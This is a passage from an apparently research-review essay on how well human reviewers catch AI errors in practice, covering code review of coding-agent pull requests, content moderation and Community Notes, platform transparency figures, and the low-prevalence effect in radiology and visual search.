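
Most commercial code is private, but companies that sell analytics software can see how their customers work on it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data from one such company, Jellyfish, covering about 300 million work events at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. It compares changes at firms that had adopted coding agents with changes at firms that adopted them later or not at all. The difference measures the effect of adoption if, without it, both groups would have changed in similar ways.

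After adopting agents, firms wrote 30 percent more lines of code and opened 23 percent more pull requests. Completed work, as recorded in project-tracking software, rose too little to be statistically reliable, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12 percent. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found a similar gap among more than 100,000 GitHub developers. AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180 percent but releases by only 30 percent. Review is one of several stages that could be holding up the extra code.

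Chen and Stratton conclude that code does get stuck in review. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026) reports their finding that average review time rose by 49 percent and comments per pull request by 35 percent. The share of pull requests for which a reviewer formally requested changes nearly doubled, from 13 to about 25 percent. Pull requests did not become significantly larger, so size can't explain these increases.

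This is the best evidence that working reviewers don't simply approve AI-written code. But requests for changes could increase because the code has got worse or because reviewers have become stricter. Suppose 18 percent of pull requests are faulty, and reviewers flag half of the faulty ones and 5 percent of the sound ones. Of every 100 pull requests, they flag about 13 and let 9 faulty ones through. The table shows two ways the flagged share could rise to about 25 percent.

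| | Faulty pull requests | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Flagged | Errors let through per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 18% | 50% | 5% | 13% | 9 |
| Worse code, same reviewers | 44% | 50% | 5% | 25% | 22 |
| Same code, stricter reviewers | 18% | 73% | 15% | 25% | 5 |

The reviewers are about equally good at telling faulty code from correct code in all three rows. In the second row, more than twice as many errors get through as before, while in the third the number falls by almost half. The same rise in requests for changes could accompany either result.

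There is some evidence for each explanation. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can lower the quality of the code that reaches reviewers. But a junior engineer they interviewed said that after AI-generated code caused outages, new rules required a senior developer to approve it. The comparison between firms can't separate the effect of agents from the effect of rules introduced with them. Jellyfish wrote, in its account of an earlier version of the research, that code quality did not seem to suffer. But Jellyfish sells tools to companies that use AI for coding, and its account gives little reason to prefer either explanation.

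### Why reviews can be slower while merges are faster

Agarwal and colleagues found that public projects merged agent-written pull requests several times faster than human-written ones from the same period. Chen and Stratton found slower reviews at Jellyfish's customers, but they compared all of a firm's pull requests before and after it adopted agents, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

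Both patterns could occur in a single company. Suppose a firm used to have 100 pull requests a week, with an average review time of 10 hours. After adopting agents, it has 123 a week. The 46 written by agents take an average of 8 hours to review, and the 77 written by humans take 19. Review is more than twice as fast for the agents' pull requests as for the humans', but the overall average has risen 49 percent, to 14.9 hours. The human-written ones might take longer than before because people now do mainly the difficult work, or because reviewers have a longer queue.

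Public projects and companies also have different review rules. A developer who runs an agent on their own open-source project can merge the result within minutes, whereas many companies require a colleague's approval. The junior engineer in Chen and Stratton's study said that only one senior engineer could approve changes on the project and had time for the junior's work about once a week. Almost all of that delay was waiting, so review time is a poor measure of how long or how carefully anyone read the code.

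Developers also choose which tasks to give to agents. Watanabe and colleagues matched pull requests by author and project but not by task, and Duma and colleagues matched only by repository. Fast merges may be appropriate if developers give agents the easier changes, but they would be worrying if developers use agents for work they don't understand well enough to do themselves.

### Following the code after it is merged

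Errors that reviewers miss are sometimes found later, when someone has to fix them. *Between the Commits* (2026) describes SZZ, a standard method for tracing a bug to its source. Researchers start with a change that fixed a bug and identify the lines it altered. They then find the earlier change that last touched those lines and treat it as the source of the bug. If AI wrote that earlier change and a person approved it, the bug is an escaped error.

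The method works less well for omissions, and physicians' checks of AI-drafted notes may have the same weakness. If an agent's code doesn't check whether a user has permission to delete a file, the fix adds new lines, and there may be no faulty line to trace. The method also misses bugs that nobody has found yet. Calculating a miss rate requires a count of the errors that reviewers caught, but *Between the Commits* points out that earlier measurements of AI coding errors leave out those that someone fixed before saving the code to the project.

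Researchers have linked review to later defects in human-written code for more than a decade. Bavota and Russo (2015) studied how review affected the chance that a change would later need a bug fix in three large open-source systems. Farrag cites research finding that parts of a program had more defects after release when developers had reviewed a smaller share of the changes to them, and that parts also had more defects when more of their reviewers lacked experience with them. Both results are correlations, since a busy team may write worse code and review less of it, but they concern what reviewers let through.

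There is much less evidence of this kind for AI-written code. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) was, to its authors' knowledge, the first study to estimate what share of repositories' bugs AI had probably written. That share alone doesn't measure how well reviewers catch errors. If AI wrote 40 percent of a project's code and 40 percent of its bugs, reviewers might have caught most of the errors in both the AI-written and human-written code, or hardly any. The outages that Chen and Stratton's interviewee described are evidence that some serious errors reached users, but one interview can't establish how often this happens, and possibly nobody reviewed the code that caused them. Duma and colleagues call for research that connects different kinds of review to what happens after a merge.

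### How the lab findings compare

Lab studies find that experience in the subject reduces missed errors, and this is the lab finding with the most support from real software work. That support comes from human-written code, where inexperienced reviewers are linked to later defects. There is no obvious reason why knowledge of a project would stop helping when an agent writes the change, but the size of the benefit could differ.

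Evidence is mixed for the finding that people check a more accurate system less carefully. Coding agents improved quickly between mid-2025 and early 2026, which might have led to more unreviewed merges, but Agarwal and colleagues found far fewer. They also cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers approved more of agents' work and commented less over time. Projects may have tightened their review rules while reviewers became less careful, and a fall in the share of merges without review would reflect only the tighter rules.

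Feedback may explain part of the tightening. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people became more sceptical of a bad AI adviser only when they learned the correct answers. Developers can get similar feedback when bugs crash a service, and the firm in Chen and Stratton's interview changed its rules after outages. But the reviewer who approved a faulty change may never hear about the outage it caused, even if the company learns from it, and less obvious bugs may produce no feedback for years.

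Explanations might persuade developers less easily than they persuaded people in the lab. Duma and colleagues cite research in which maintainers were less likely to accept an agent's pull request when its description did not match the code. At least some reviewers seem to compare the description with the code, or to react to the confusion a mismatch causes. Neither response helps when an agent has misunderstood the task and accurately describes its wrong solution.

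We can't tell from the repository and company records whether developers miss 30 to 70 percent of errors, as people did in the lab, because that would require a list of the errors in the code before review. We also can't tell whether developers with AI do worse than the better of the two alone, as the lab studies found. That would require reliable measures of how many errors agents and developers each make when they do the same tasks alone, but in real projects people decide which tasks to hand over.

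## How well do human moderators check automated moderation?

Content moderators on social media mostly check the judgments of a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, whereas physicians and developers check text or code that an AI has written. The classifier has judged that a post probably breaks a rule, and the moderator decides whether it does. Platforms make hundreds of millions of these decisions a year, and EU law requires them to publish figures on their errors. But almost none of those figures measure how well moderators check the classifiers, so there is little field evidence on the question.

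### Which posts moderators see

A classifier scores each post by how likely it is to break a rule. Typically, the platform removes the highest-scoring posts automatically, sends less certain cases to moderators, and leaves the rest up. X's *DSA Transparency Report*, published under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), describes a similar system, in which the model's past accuracy helps determine whether X acts on a flag at once or sends it to a person first. Users can report posts that stay up and appeal removals.

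Most removals happen without human review. *Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) analysed 439 million decisions by eight large platforms and found that automated systems enforced the vast majority. According to Social Media Today, TikTok's systems acted on 93.8 percent of violating content without human review in the second half of 2025. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) puts the automated share of removals at 94.1 percent for the following six months.

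Suppose a platform sorts 10,000 posts like this:

| Classifier score | Posts | Posts that break a rule | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 300 | 290 | The platform removes them automatically |
| Middle | 400 | 150 | A moderator decides |
| Low | 9,300 | 60 | They stay up |

Of the 400 posts in the queue, 250 break no rule. If each of those counts as a mistaken flag, 62.5 percent of the flags are errors, a higher rate than in most lab studies. Moderators therefore see errors often, unlike a physician checking drafts that are mostly fine. But unless a user complains, they don't see the 10 wrongful removals or the 60 violations that stayed up, so the platform still makes those 70 errors even if moderators judge every post in the queue correctly.

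The queue also contains harder cases than a random sample would. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes this as a deliberate choice, with automation handling easy cases and humans handling those that depend on context, values or unclear intent. In the experiment in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), 1,854 American adults each saw 15 randomly drawn pairs of posts and picked the one more likely to violate a policy like X's. The choices that people found difficult were also difficult for AI models. If that holds for classifiers too, moderators will also have trouble with the posts a classifier is unsure about. Error rates from random samples would then be too low for the queue, although training lowers moderators' error rates.

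### Letting people decide where to trust a classifier

Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, tested a way to use human judgment without having a person check every comment. They asked 240 crowdworkers to find the kinds of comments that a toxicity classifier judged reliably. Participants searched for a keyword, looked at how the model judged comments containing it, and added the keyword as a rule if they thought the model judged those comments well. The model could then flag a comment only if it contained a chosen keyword. Some participants also saw explanations of the model's predictions.

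Adding participants' rules to the model raised precision, the share of flagged comments that really were toxic, whether the model had learned from the same kind of comments or from different ones. The combination beat keyword rules without a model only when the model had learned from the same kind. Explanations helped participants find rules more efficiently.

This is an exception to the average result of Vaccaro and colleagues, who found that people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone. But the human side of the comparison was a list of keywords, not a person reading each comment. Precision also leaves out the toxic comments that nobody flags. Suppose a model flags 100 comments, 70 of them toxic, and the rules cut this to 40, 36 of them toxic. Precision rises from 70 to 90 percent, but 34 toxic comments that the model had found stay up. Lai and colleagues accepted this because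 moderators, often volunteers, don't have time to look for every toxic comment.

The researchers also tried a version of their model on a Reddit forum, where it reported comments it classified as toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it raised too many false alarms. This is only an anecdote, but it is an example of workers' freedom to stop using an AI.

### Wikipedia editors who see flags

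Wikipedia provides better evidence of how a machine's flag affects real decisions. Software there scores edits by how likely they are to be damaging and highlights those above a threshold, and volunteer editors decide whether to revert them. *Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (TeBlunthuis et al., 2020) compared edits scoring just above a threshold with those just below it. These edits are nearly alike apart from the flag, so any jump in reverts at the threshold is probably due to the flag. The comparison covers only edits near a threshold.

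Editors reverted flagged edits more often, especially edits by established users, whose work might otherwise get less scrutiny. Other editors were also less likely to undo these reverts. This suggests that the flags helped editors find real damage and didn't just lead them to revert good edits. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an editor who considers undoing a revert may have seen the same flag. The comparison also can't provide a miss rate, because a revert is only an editor's opinion.

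### Volunteers who rate AI-written notes

Community Notes are short explanations that appear under misleading posts on X. Volunteers propose notes and rate them, and an algorithm selects those that a broad range of raters find helpful. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed letting AI write notes too, with only people rating them. X now works this way, so volunteers routinely check AI-written text before the public sees it.

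In a field test reported in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), 13.07 percent of the notes an AI system proposed reached "helpful" status, compared with 18.02 percent of those humans proposed. The gap isn't clear evidence that volunteers catch the AI's errors, because the AI submitted its notes later and so got fewer ratings, and the algorithm penalises notes with few ratings. The AI also had a higher success rate than 84.7 percent of individual human writers, which is possible despite its lower overall rate if a minority of people write most of the successful notes.

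*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that AI writers supported 86 percent growth in the number of helpful notes shown on X, mostly on posts for which no person had proposed a note. This is a large gain in coverage, but raters can find a false note helpful. Because the count of notes shown doesn't separate true notes from false ones, it can't be used to calculate how often raters miss false notes.

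Since February 2026, volunteers have also been able to change a note while it is being written. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes a feature in which X's language model Grok drafts a note and revises it in response to ratings and suggestions. Volunteers can therefore get an error fixed instead of only voting against the note. As with physicians' edits, though, the number of changes is not a measure of how many errors they missed.

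### What platforms report about accuracy

The DSA requires very large platforms to report on their moderation at least every six months, including the error rates of their automated systems. The first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, compared the reports of eight social media platforms for the second half of 2025. These are some of the figures that platforms gave for their own systems:

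| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% |
| YouTube (users' posts) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% |

Accuracy normally means the share of all a system's decisions that were right, precision the share of its removals that were right, and recall the share of all rule-breaking posts that it removed. Facebook's figures can therefore be consistent, even though they look contradictory. If a system judges a million posts, 100 of which break a rule, and removes 52 of those along with 2 harmless ones, its recall is 52 percent and its precision 96 percent. Its accuracy is 99.995 percent because almost every post was harmless.

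TikTok's recall is identical to the share of violating content that its systems handled without human review. This suggests that TikTok counted only violations found by its systems or by people. If so, harmful posts that nobody noticed don't lower the figure.

TikTok's accuracy figures are also hard to compare over time. In *Digital Services Act* (2025), the company reported 99.2 percent accuracy for the first half of 2025 without explaining its method. The fall to 91.8 percent in the next half-year may reflect a new definition more than worse moderation. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out that the law doesn't define accuracy. A platform can estimate it by reviewing a sample of decisions again, or count every decision that wasn't overturned on appeal as accurate. With the second method, a platform can raise its reported accuracy by rejecting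 more appeals.

None of these figures measures how well moderators check the classifiers. It is often unclear whether a person checked a decision at all. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation but labelled no decisions in the EU's public database as fully automated. X labelled nearly all of its decisions there as not automated, although it had made them almost instantly.

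### Why an appeal reversal rate is not a miss rate

EU users appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own systems in the first two years of the DSA, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The 30 percent covers only appealed decisions, so it is not the error rate of all decisions. People who think a removal was fair have little reason to appeal, and some who were wronged don't bother.

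When a moderator restores a harmless post that a classifier removed, the moderator has caught the classifier's error. The rate at which posts are restored on appeal therefore doesn't measure how often moderators miss errors. A miss is an appeal that the moderator wrongly rejects, and the statistics count it as a correct removal.

Suppose a platform automatically removes a million posts, 50,000 (5 percent) of them wrongly. Users appeal 100,000 removals, including 40,000 of the wrongful ones. Moderators restore 30,000 posts, all of them wrongly removed, so the reversal rate is 30 percent and moderators missed 25 percent of the errors they reviewed. Those 10,000 missed errors, plus the 10,000 that no one appealed, leave 40 percent of the wrongful removals in place. Outsiders who know only the number of appeals and reversals can calculate the reversal rate but not the other percentages.

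Appeals can still establish a minimum. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, who work at Meta, show that

share of removals that were wrong ≥ (1 − ε) × R / D

where D is the number of removals, R is how many of those the platform later reversed, and ε is the share of reversals that did not correct a mistake, for example because the user supplied new evidence. In the example above, ε is zero and at least 3 percent of the removals were wrong. The formula works whoever chooses to appeal, because errors that nobody appeals can only make the true share higher. For the same reason, a low number of reversals is not evidence that a platform makes few mistakes.

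Posts that a platform wrongly leaves up seldom enter these counts, because their authors have no reason to complain and only someone who reported the post can appeal. Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters* lists 153 appeals on Tumblr for the second half of 2025. Automattic classed 144 as invalid because they didn't concern an earlier report, rejected 8 and approved 1. Nine valid appeals aren't enough to estimate how much harmful content Tumblr's moderators missed.

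### When people disagree about the rule

All these measures depend on someone knowing which posts break the rules. In December 2025 a Czech photographer disputed Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in which both nipples were blurred. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles such disputes under the DSA, decided that Meta's own policy allowed the photo for adults, and Meta restored it.

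Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. Where the Centre's staff could review the content, they disagreed with 52 percent of nearly 600 removals and 63 percent of more than 2,100 decisions to leave a post up. These rates cover only decisions that people chose to dispute, and about two-thirds of the disputes over posts left up concerned hate speech, many of them brought by organisations that campaign against it. The rates are therefore probably far higher than they would be for ordinary decisions.

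The Centre's decisions aren't binding. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from three campaigning organisations and knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. Moderators within one company can also need help agreeing on what a rule means. X holds frequent sessions to align its moderators' understanding, and they can ask for second and third opinions on content that isn't obviously illegal.

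Experiments avoid this problem by fixing the answers in advance. In *ComplLLM* (2026), for example, participants predicted whether the last response in each of 28 conversations was "toxic" or "not toxic". At work, the answer key is usually another person's judgment. If a moderator is right with probability a, the key is right with probability k, and their mistakes are independent, then in a task with two possible answers

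measured accuracy = a × k + (1 − a) × (1 − k)

If their mistakes are independent, a moderator who is right 90 percent of the time will score 78 percent against an answer key that is right 85 percent of the time. But moderators and the people who audit them often make the same mistakes because they learn from the same rulebook. If both have learned the same misreading of a rule, the moderator can score 100 percent on posts that both judge wrongly. Disputed rules can therefore make measured accuracy too low or too high. A platform's reported accuracy of 99 percent may reflect agreement among its reviewers rather than agreement with users or outside experts.

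### How the lab findings compare

The Centre's 52 and 63 percent are the shares of disputed decisions that outsiders considered wrong. Lab studies measure miss rates, so the moderation evidence can't confirm or contradict their range of 30 to 70 percent, even though the Centre's figures happen to fall within it.

Evidence from real moderation work on Wikipedia supports the general lab finding that a machine's verdict changes what people decide. The extra reverts that resulted seem to have been mostly justified. Many lab studies found harm because the advice was often wrong, so their results are compatible with Wikipedia's.

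Moderation would also be a good place to test Jones and colleagues' finding that reviewers need feedback to learn how far to trust a system. X audits new moderators' decisions and requires same-day coaching on any mistake, whereas most physicians and developers take much longer to learn of an error they missed. If the finding holds at work, moderators should get better at recognising where a classifier fails. Outsiders could check this if platforms published moderators' audit scores separately for cases the classifier got right and cases it got wrong.

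## Do reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare?

Unlike moderators, physicians who check AI-drafted notes seldom come across a serious mistake. In visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. If it also applies to checking AI outputs, experiments in which half the outputs are wrong will underestimate the share of errors that reviewers miss at work.

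### Searching for things that are seldom there

Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, describes how his group first studied the effect by asking people with no special training to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 percent when the share of pictures with a target fell from 50 to 1 percent. False alarms became less common. The group used non-experts because radiologists don't have time to read the thousands of cases such a study needs. At 1 percent, 2,000 pictures contain only 20 targets.

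*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes a leading explanation, in which people shift two thresholds when targets are rare. They require more evidence before calling something a target, and they search for less time before deciding that there isn't one.

Stopping sooner can't be the whole explanation. In *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) studied people who watched a changing display continuously, so there were no separate pictures they could stop searching too soon. They attributed the effect to how much evidence people needed before responding. Making reviewers spend longer on each output might therefore solve only part of the problem.

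Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications between conditions with rare targets (1 to 30 percent) and conditions in which targets appeared about half the time. When targets were rare, people were much less willing to report one. Their criterion was stricter by 1.80 standard deviations, while d′, which measures the ability to tell targets from non-targets, showed no reliable change. Professionals and novices did not differ reliably. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which may mean that some weak results went unpublished and the average is too high.

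Lab studies could overstate or understate the effect in real jobs. The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every picture whether they were right. Such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, and few jobs provide it, so Caruso and colleagues think lab studies may overstate the effect. But targets in experiments are often not very rare. *You shall not pass*, a study of people checking photo IDs, used mismatched faces in 10 or 20 percent of cases. Its authors estimate that fewer than 1 percent of real travellers present a fake ID, so they expect more misses in real jobs.

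### Fifty cancers in a clinic's ordinary work

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) measured the effect among experts doing their jobs. They chose 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, and gave them fictitious names and records. Over nine months, they slipped these cases into the screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital in Boston. The radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising an inserted case. The additions raised the share of cases with cancer from about 0.3 percent to about 1 percent.

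Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a lab session of about three hours. They knew it was a study. The table gives the published error rates and what follows from them.

| | Clinic, about 1% cancers | Lab, 50% cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases flagged | 20% | 27% |
| d′ | 1.37 | 1.79 |
| c | 0.16 | −0.28 |
| Missed cancers per 10,000 cases at 1% | 30 | 12 |

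The lab's miss rate implies 12 missed cancers in 10,000 ordinary cases, while the clinic's rate implies 30. The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false alarms was not. The 15 cancers that radiologists missed in the clinic were visible to lab readers. All six readers found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight.

A stricter criterion explains only part of the gap. If the radiologists had kept their lab d′ of 1.79 and merely become cautious enough to reach the clinic's false alarm rate of 20 percent, then

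z(hit rate) = 1.79 + z(0.20) = 1.79 − 0.84 = 0.95

which corresponds to a hit rate of 83 percent and a miss rate of 17 percent. The shift in criterion therefore accounts for a rise from 12 to 17 percent, and the rise from 17 to 30 needs another explanation. The radiologists in the clinic seem to have been worse at telling cancers from normal cases, perhaps because they had less time or more interruptions.

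Chance could also have contributed, because the clinic's false alarm rate is based on only 50 readings. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 11 to 33 percent. If the true rate was 12 percent, a shift in criterion alone would produce a miss rate of 27 percent, leaving hardly anything else to explain.

The larger problem is that the setting changed along with the frequency of cancer. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation is an unlikely cause, since radiologists should try harder with patients they believe are real than with study cases. But people may also try harder when they know someone is scoring them, as Soh and colleagues acknowledged about their own tests. Gur and colleagues found that radiologists did better in the clinic than in the lab. The clinic figures also pool readings from 14 people, each of whom saw about eight of the test cases. The pattern was the same among the six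 who read cases in both settings, but they provided only 41 percent of the clinic readings.

Evans and colleagues could hardly have avoided this compromise, because the radiologists would have noticed at once if the share of cancers in the clinic had been raised to even 10 percent. Wolfe later suggested that perhaps half of the errors in breast screening come from low prevalence. That estimate depends on attributing the whole difference between clinic and lab to the rarity of cancer, and the study can't establish that rarity was the only cause.

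Theory alone would have greatly overestimated the clinic's miss rate. By the formula for β*, an ideal reader would require 99 times as much evidence at 1 percent prevalence as at 50 percent, if they weighed misses and false alarms the same way in both cases. Starting from the lab's d′ and criterion, that reader would miss about 92 percent of the cancers, but the radiologists missed 30 percent. They may have considered a missed cancer far worse when the patient seemed real, or people may adjust less than an ideal reader would.

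### When only the apparent frequency changes

A later experiment separated the effect of frequency from that of setting. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) asked 290 users of DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small prizes by labelling medical images, to identify blasts, a kind of cancerous white blood cell. For everyone, 20 percent of the unlabelled images showed blasts. A third of the images came with feedback, and the researchers set the share of blasts among those at either 20 or 50 percent.

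Participants who saw few blasts in the feedback images missed about 35 to 40 percent of the blasts in the unlabelled ones. Those who saw more blasts in the feedback images missed fewer but had more false alarms. The unlabelled images contained the same share of blasts for both groups, so the difference came from how common blasts seemed to participants.

Reviewers judge how often an AI system errs mainly by the errors they notice. Suppose 6 percent of drafts are faulty and a careful physician catches half of the errors. The physician sees errors in only 3 percent of drafts, and may become less suspicious and catch even fewer. Whether this happens at work is unknown, but it would be hard for the physician to detect, since each missed error makes the system seem more reliable.

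Adding reviewers may not help if they all have the same impression. Epping and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which students classified cells and knew that only 10 percent were blasts. The students missed 51 percent of the blasts on average, and majority votes of seven students missed more than single students did. Majority voting helps on cases that most reviewers get right but makes things worse on the others. An employer could instead recheck any output that even one reviewer flags, though this would produce more false alarms.

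The students received no feedback in the main part of that experiment, so feedback isn't necessary for a high miss rate when people already know that targets are rare. A company gives its staff the same kind of information when it tells them a model is 98 percent accurate.

### Do people check a more reliable system less well?

In these studies the rare thing was a cancer or a cell, but for people who verify AI outputs, it is the AI's mistake. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, for example, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) made mismatched faces rare, but their AI system was always right, and no participant matched its accuracy. To learn how rare AI errors affect checking, researchers have to vary how often the AI is wrong, or how often people believe it is.

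Researchers on automation have long suspected that people monitor a machine less well the more reliable it is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more of a system's failures when it failed more often. Even then, they detected fewer than people who did the task manually.

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) tested 193 people, mostly students, on 120 simulated missions. In each mission, a decision aid recommended one of two uncrewed vehicles, and the participant accepted the advice or chose the other vehicle. The aid gave accurate information on 65 percent of the missions for some participants and 90 percent for others. Participants with the more reliable aid took about 14 seconds to make a correct decision, and the others took about 17.

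Whether they also missed more errors depended on the display. When the display showed how the aid had calculated its scores, participants accepted 35 percent of the wrong recommendations from the more reliable aid and 24 percent from the less reliable one. Reliability made no significant difference when the display had less detail, or across both displays combined. Oddly, the paradox appeared only with the extra detail, which was meant to help people spot mistakes. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people with the more reliable aid didn't examine the detail closely.

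People's beliefs about an AI's reliability can by themselves affect how many of its errors they miss. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) had 94 people, recruited from universities, judge whether pairs of photographs showed the same face, with help from an AI system that was right about 93 percent of the time. For some pairs, they told participants that the system was 95 percent accurate, and for others, 70 percent. Their statistical model implies that a typical participant would miss about 27 percent of the system's mistakes after hearing the higher figure and about 21 percent after hearing the lower one. The difference is modest, but the AI's actual error rate was nearly the same in both conditions, so harder or rarer mistakes can't explain it.

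The best-known evidence for the paradox is the recruiting experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, which found worse performance with a better AI system. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each, built from survey data on people whose mathematical ability was known. The AI's recommendations were 85 percent accurate for one group and 75 percent accurate for another. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each application and scored lower on a measure that combined their decisions with their confidence, but they did not score significantly lower on the decisions alone.

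In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) calculates from Dell'Acqua's results that recruiters made the right decision about 74 percent of the time with the better system, 75 percent with the weaker one and 72 percent with no AI. The better system alone would have been right 85 percent of the time, so for every 100 applications, recruiters using it overturned about 11 more correct recommendations than wrong ones. These recruiters would have done better by accepting every recommendation, so "asleep at the wheel" poorly describes why they did worse than the AI.

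Collins also points out that the instructions differed in wording as well as percentages. Recruiters with the better system read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", while the others read "well" and "some mistakes". This wording might have caused the difference in effort. The experiment is reasonable evidence that people put less effort into checking a system they believe is better, but weak evidence that this makes their decisions worse.

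*Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* found that mind wandering did not depend on a system's reliability. This gives little support to the common explanation that people's minds wander more when a system seldom fails, though the experiment had only 16 participants, too few to settle the matter. Reviewers may instead check less on purpose. If a check takes two minutes and one output in five is faulty, a reviewer who catches every error finds one every ten minutes on average. If one in a hundred is faulty, finding one takes 200 minutes. A sensible reviewer with other work to do will spend less time checking in the second case, unless the errors are very serious.

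Reviewers can still check poorly when errors are common, though. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. The model got 76 (62 percent) wrong, and people who saw its suggestions adopted the wrong ones more than half the time. The questions were probably hard for people too.

All these tasks had a fixed set of answers, and the AI was wrong far more than 1 percent of the time. There is much less evidence about rare mistakes in AI-written text or code. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) varied whether people saw one, three or five errors by a generative AI system, but it measured how willing they were to use the system, not how well they caught later errors. The shift towards caution about flagging is very consistent in visual search, so something similar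 probably happens with text. But a reader of a draft can use meaning and memory as well as sight, so the effect could be much larger or smaller.

### How rare errors are in real drafts

Errors are usually more common in experiments than in deployed systems, but the gap depends on what counts as an error. About a fifth of the AI outputs were faulty in the experiments by Si and colleagues and by Biro and colleagues. In the pilot at Davis, a larger share of drafts had some problem, but a far smaller share had a serious one.

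A physician at Davis therefore constantly saw imperfect drafts but rarely saw dangerous ones. If the low-prevalence effect applies separately to each kind of error, the physician would readily notice awkward or slightly wrong sentences but be slow to suspect a wrong dose. Alternatively, the frequent small errors might keep the physician alert to all errors. Nobody seems to have tested which happens.

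It is also unclear whether error frequency should be counted by draft or by sentence. If hallucinations affect about 1.5 percent of sentences, as in the research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, and occur independently, about 26 percent of 20-sentence notes contain at least one. A physician who judges whole notes would encounter errors often, but one who judges each sentence would encounter them about as rarely as the Boston radiologists encountered cancers during the study.

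Reviewers can miss many errors even when errors are common, as clinicians did when they missed nearly half of those in the paediatric emergency department's drafts. They also missed more wrong abbreviations than unsupported additions, although the two were equally common, so frequency can't explain that difference.

### A higher miss rate with fewer escaped errors

As models improve, errors become rarer, and they may also become harder to spot if developers remove the obvious ones first. Both changes can raise the miss rate, but the number of errors reviewers miss also depends on how many there were to begin with, as the invented figures in this table illustrate.

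| Per 1,000 outputs | Earlier model | Better model |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 200 | 20 |
| Miss rate | 30% | 60% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 140 | 8 |
| Errors that escape | 60 | 12 |

Reviewers miss twice the share of errors with the better model, but only a fifth as many errors escape (12 instead of 60). The better model would be safer than the earlier one even without review, because it makes only 20 errors in total. Reviewers therefore add less value than before, stopping 8 errors instead of 140.

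The results of Gegoff and colleagues fit this pattern. The aid gave inaccurate information on 42 missions in the less reliable condition and 12 in the more reliable one, a fall of 71 percent. Where the miss rate rose, it went from 24 to 35 percent, an increase of less than half. More wrong choices therefore probably went uncaught with the less reliable aid, although some inaccurate information still led to the right recommendation. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* also cites research in which people with highly reliable automation made more accurate decisions overall.

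A small improvement in AI accuracy can still leave people worse off if reviewers miss a larger share of the remaining errors. If faulty outputs fall from 100 to 80 per 1,000 while the miss rate rises from 40 to 55 percent, escaped errors rise from 40 to 44. Higher volume can also increase escaped errors, even if the miss rate stays the same. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of a review agency that halves its error rate while applications triple, so harmful approvals rise by half.

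If an organisation's miss rate rises after a model upgrade, it needs to know whether the remaining errors are rarer or harder to recognise. If they are only rarer, reviewers can still recognise them but have become too reluctant to flag them or too quick to stop looking. If they are harder to recognise, reviewers may need better evidence or more knowledge of the subject. Evans and colleagues could compare the clinic with the lab because the radiologists read the same 100 cases in both. But a hospital that compares this year's missed errors with last year's is comparing different errors.

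## Do higher stakes, pay and accountability make people check better?

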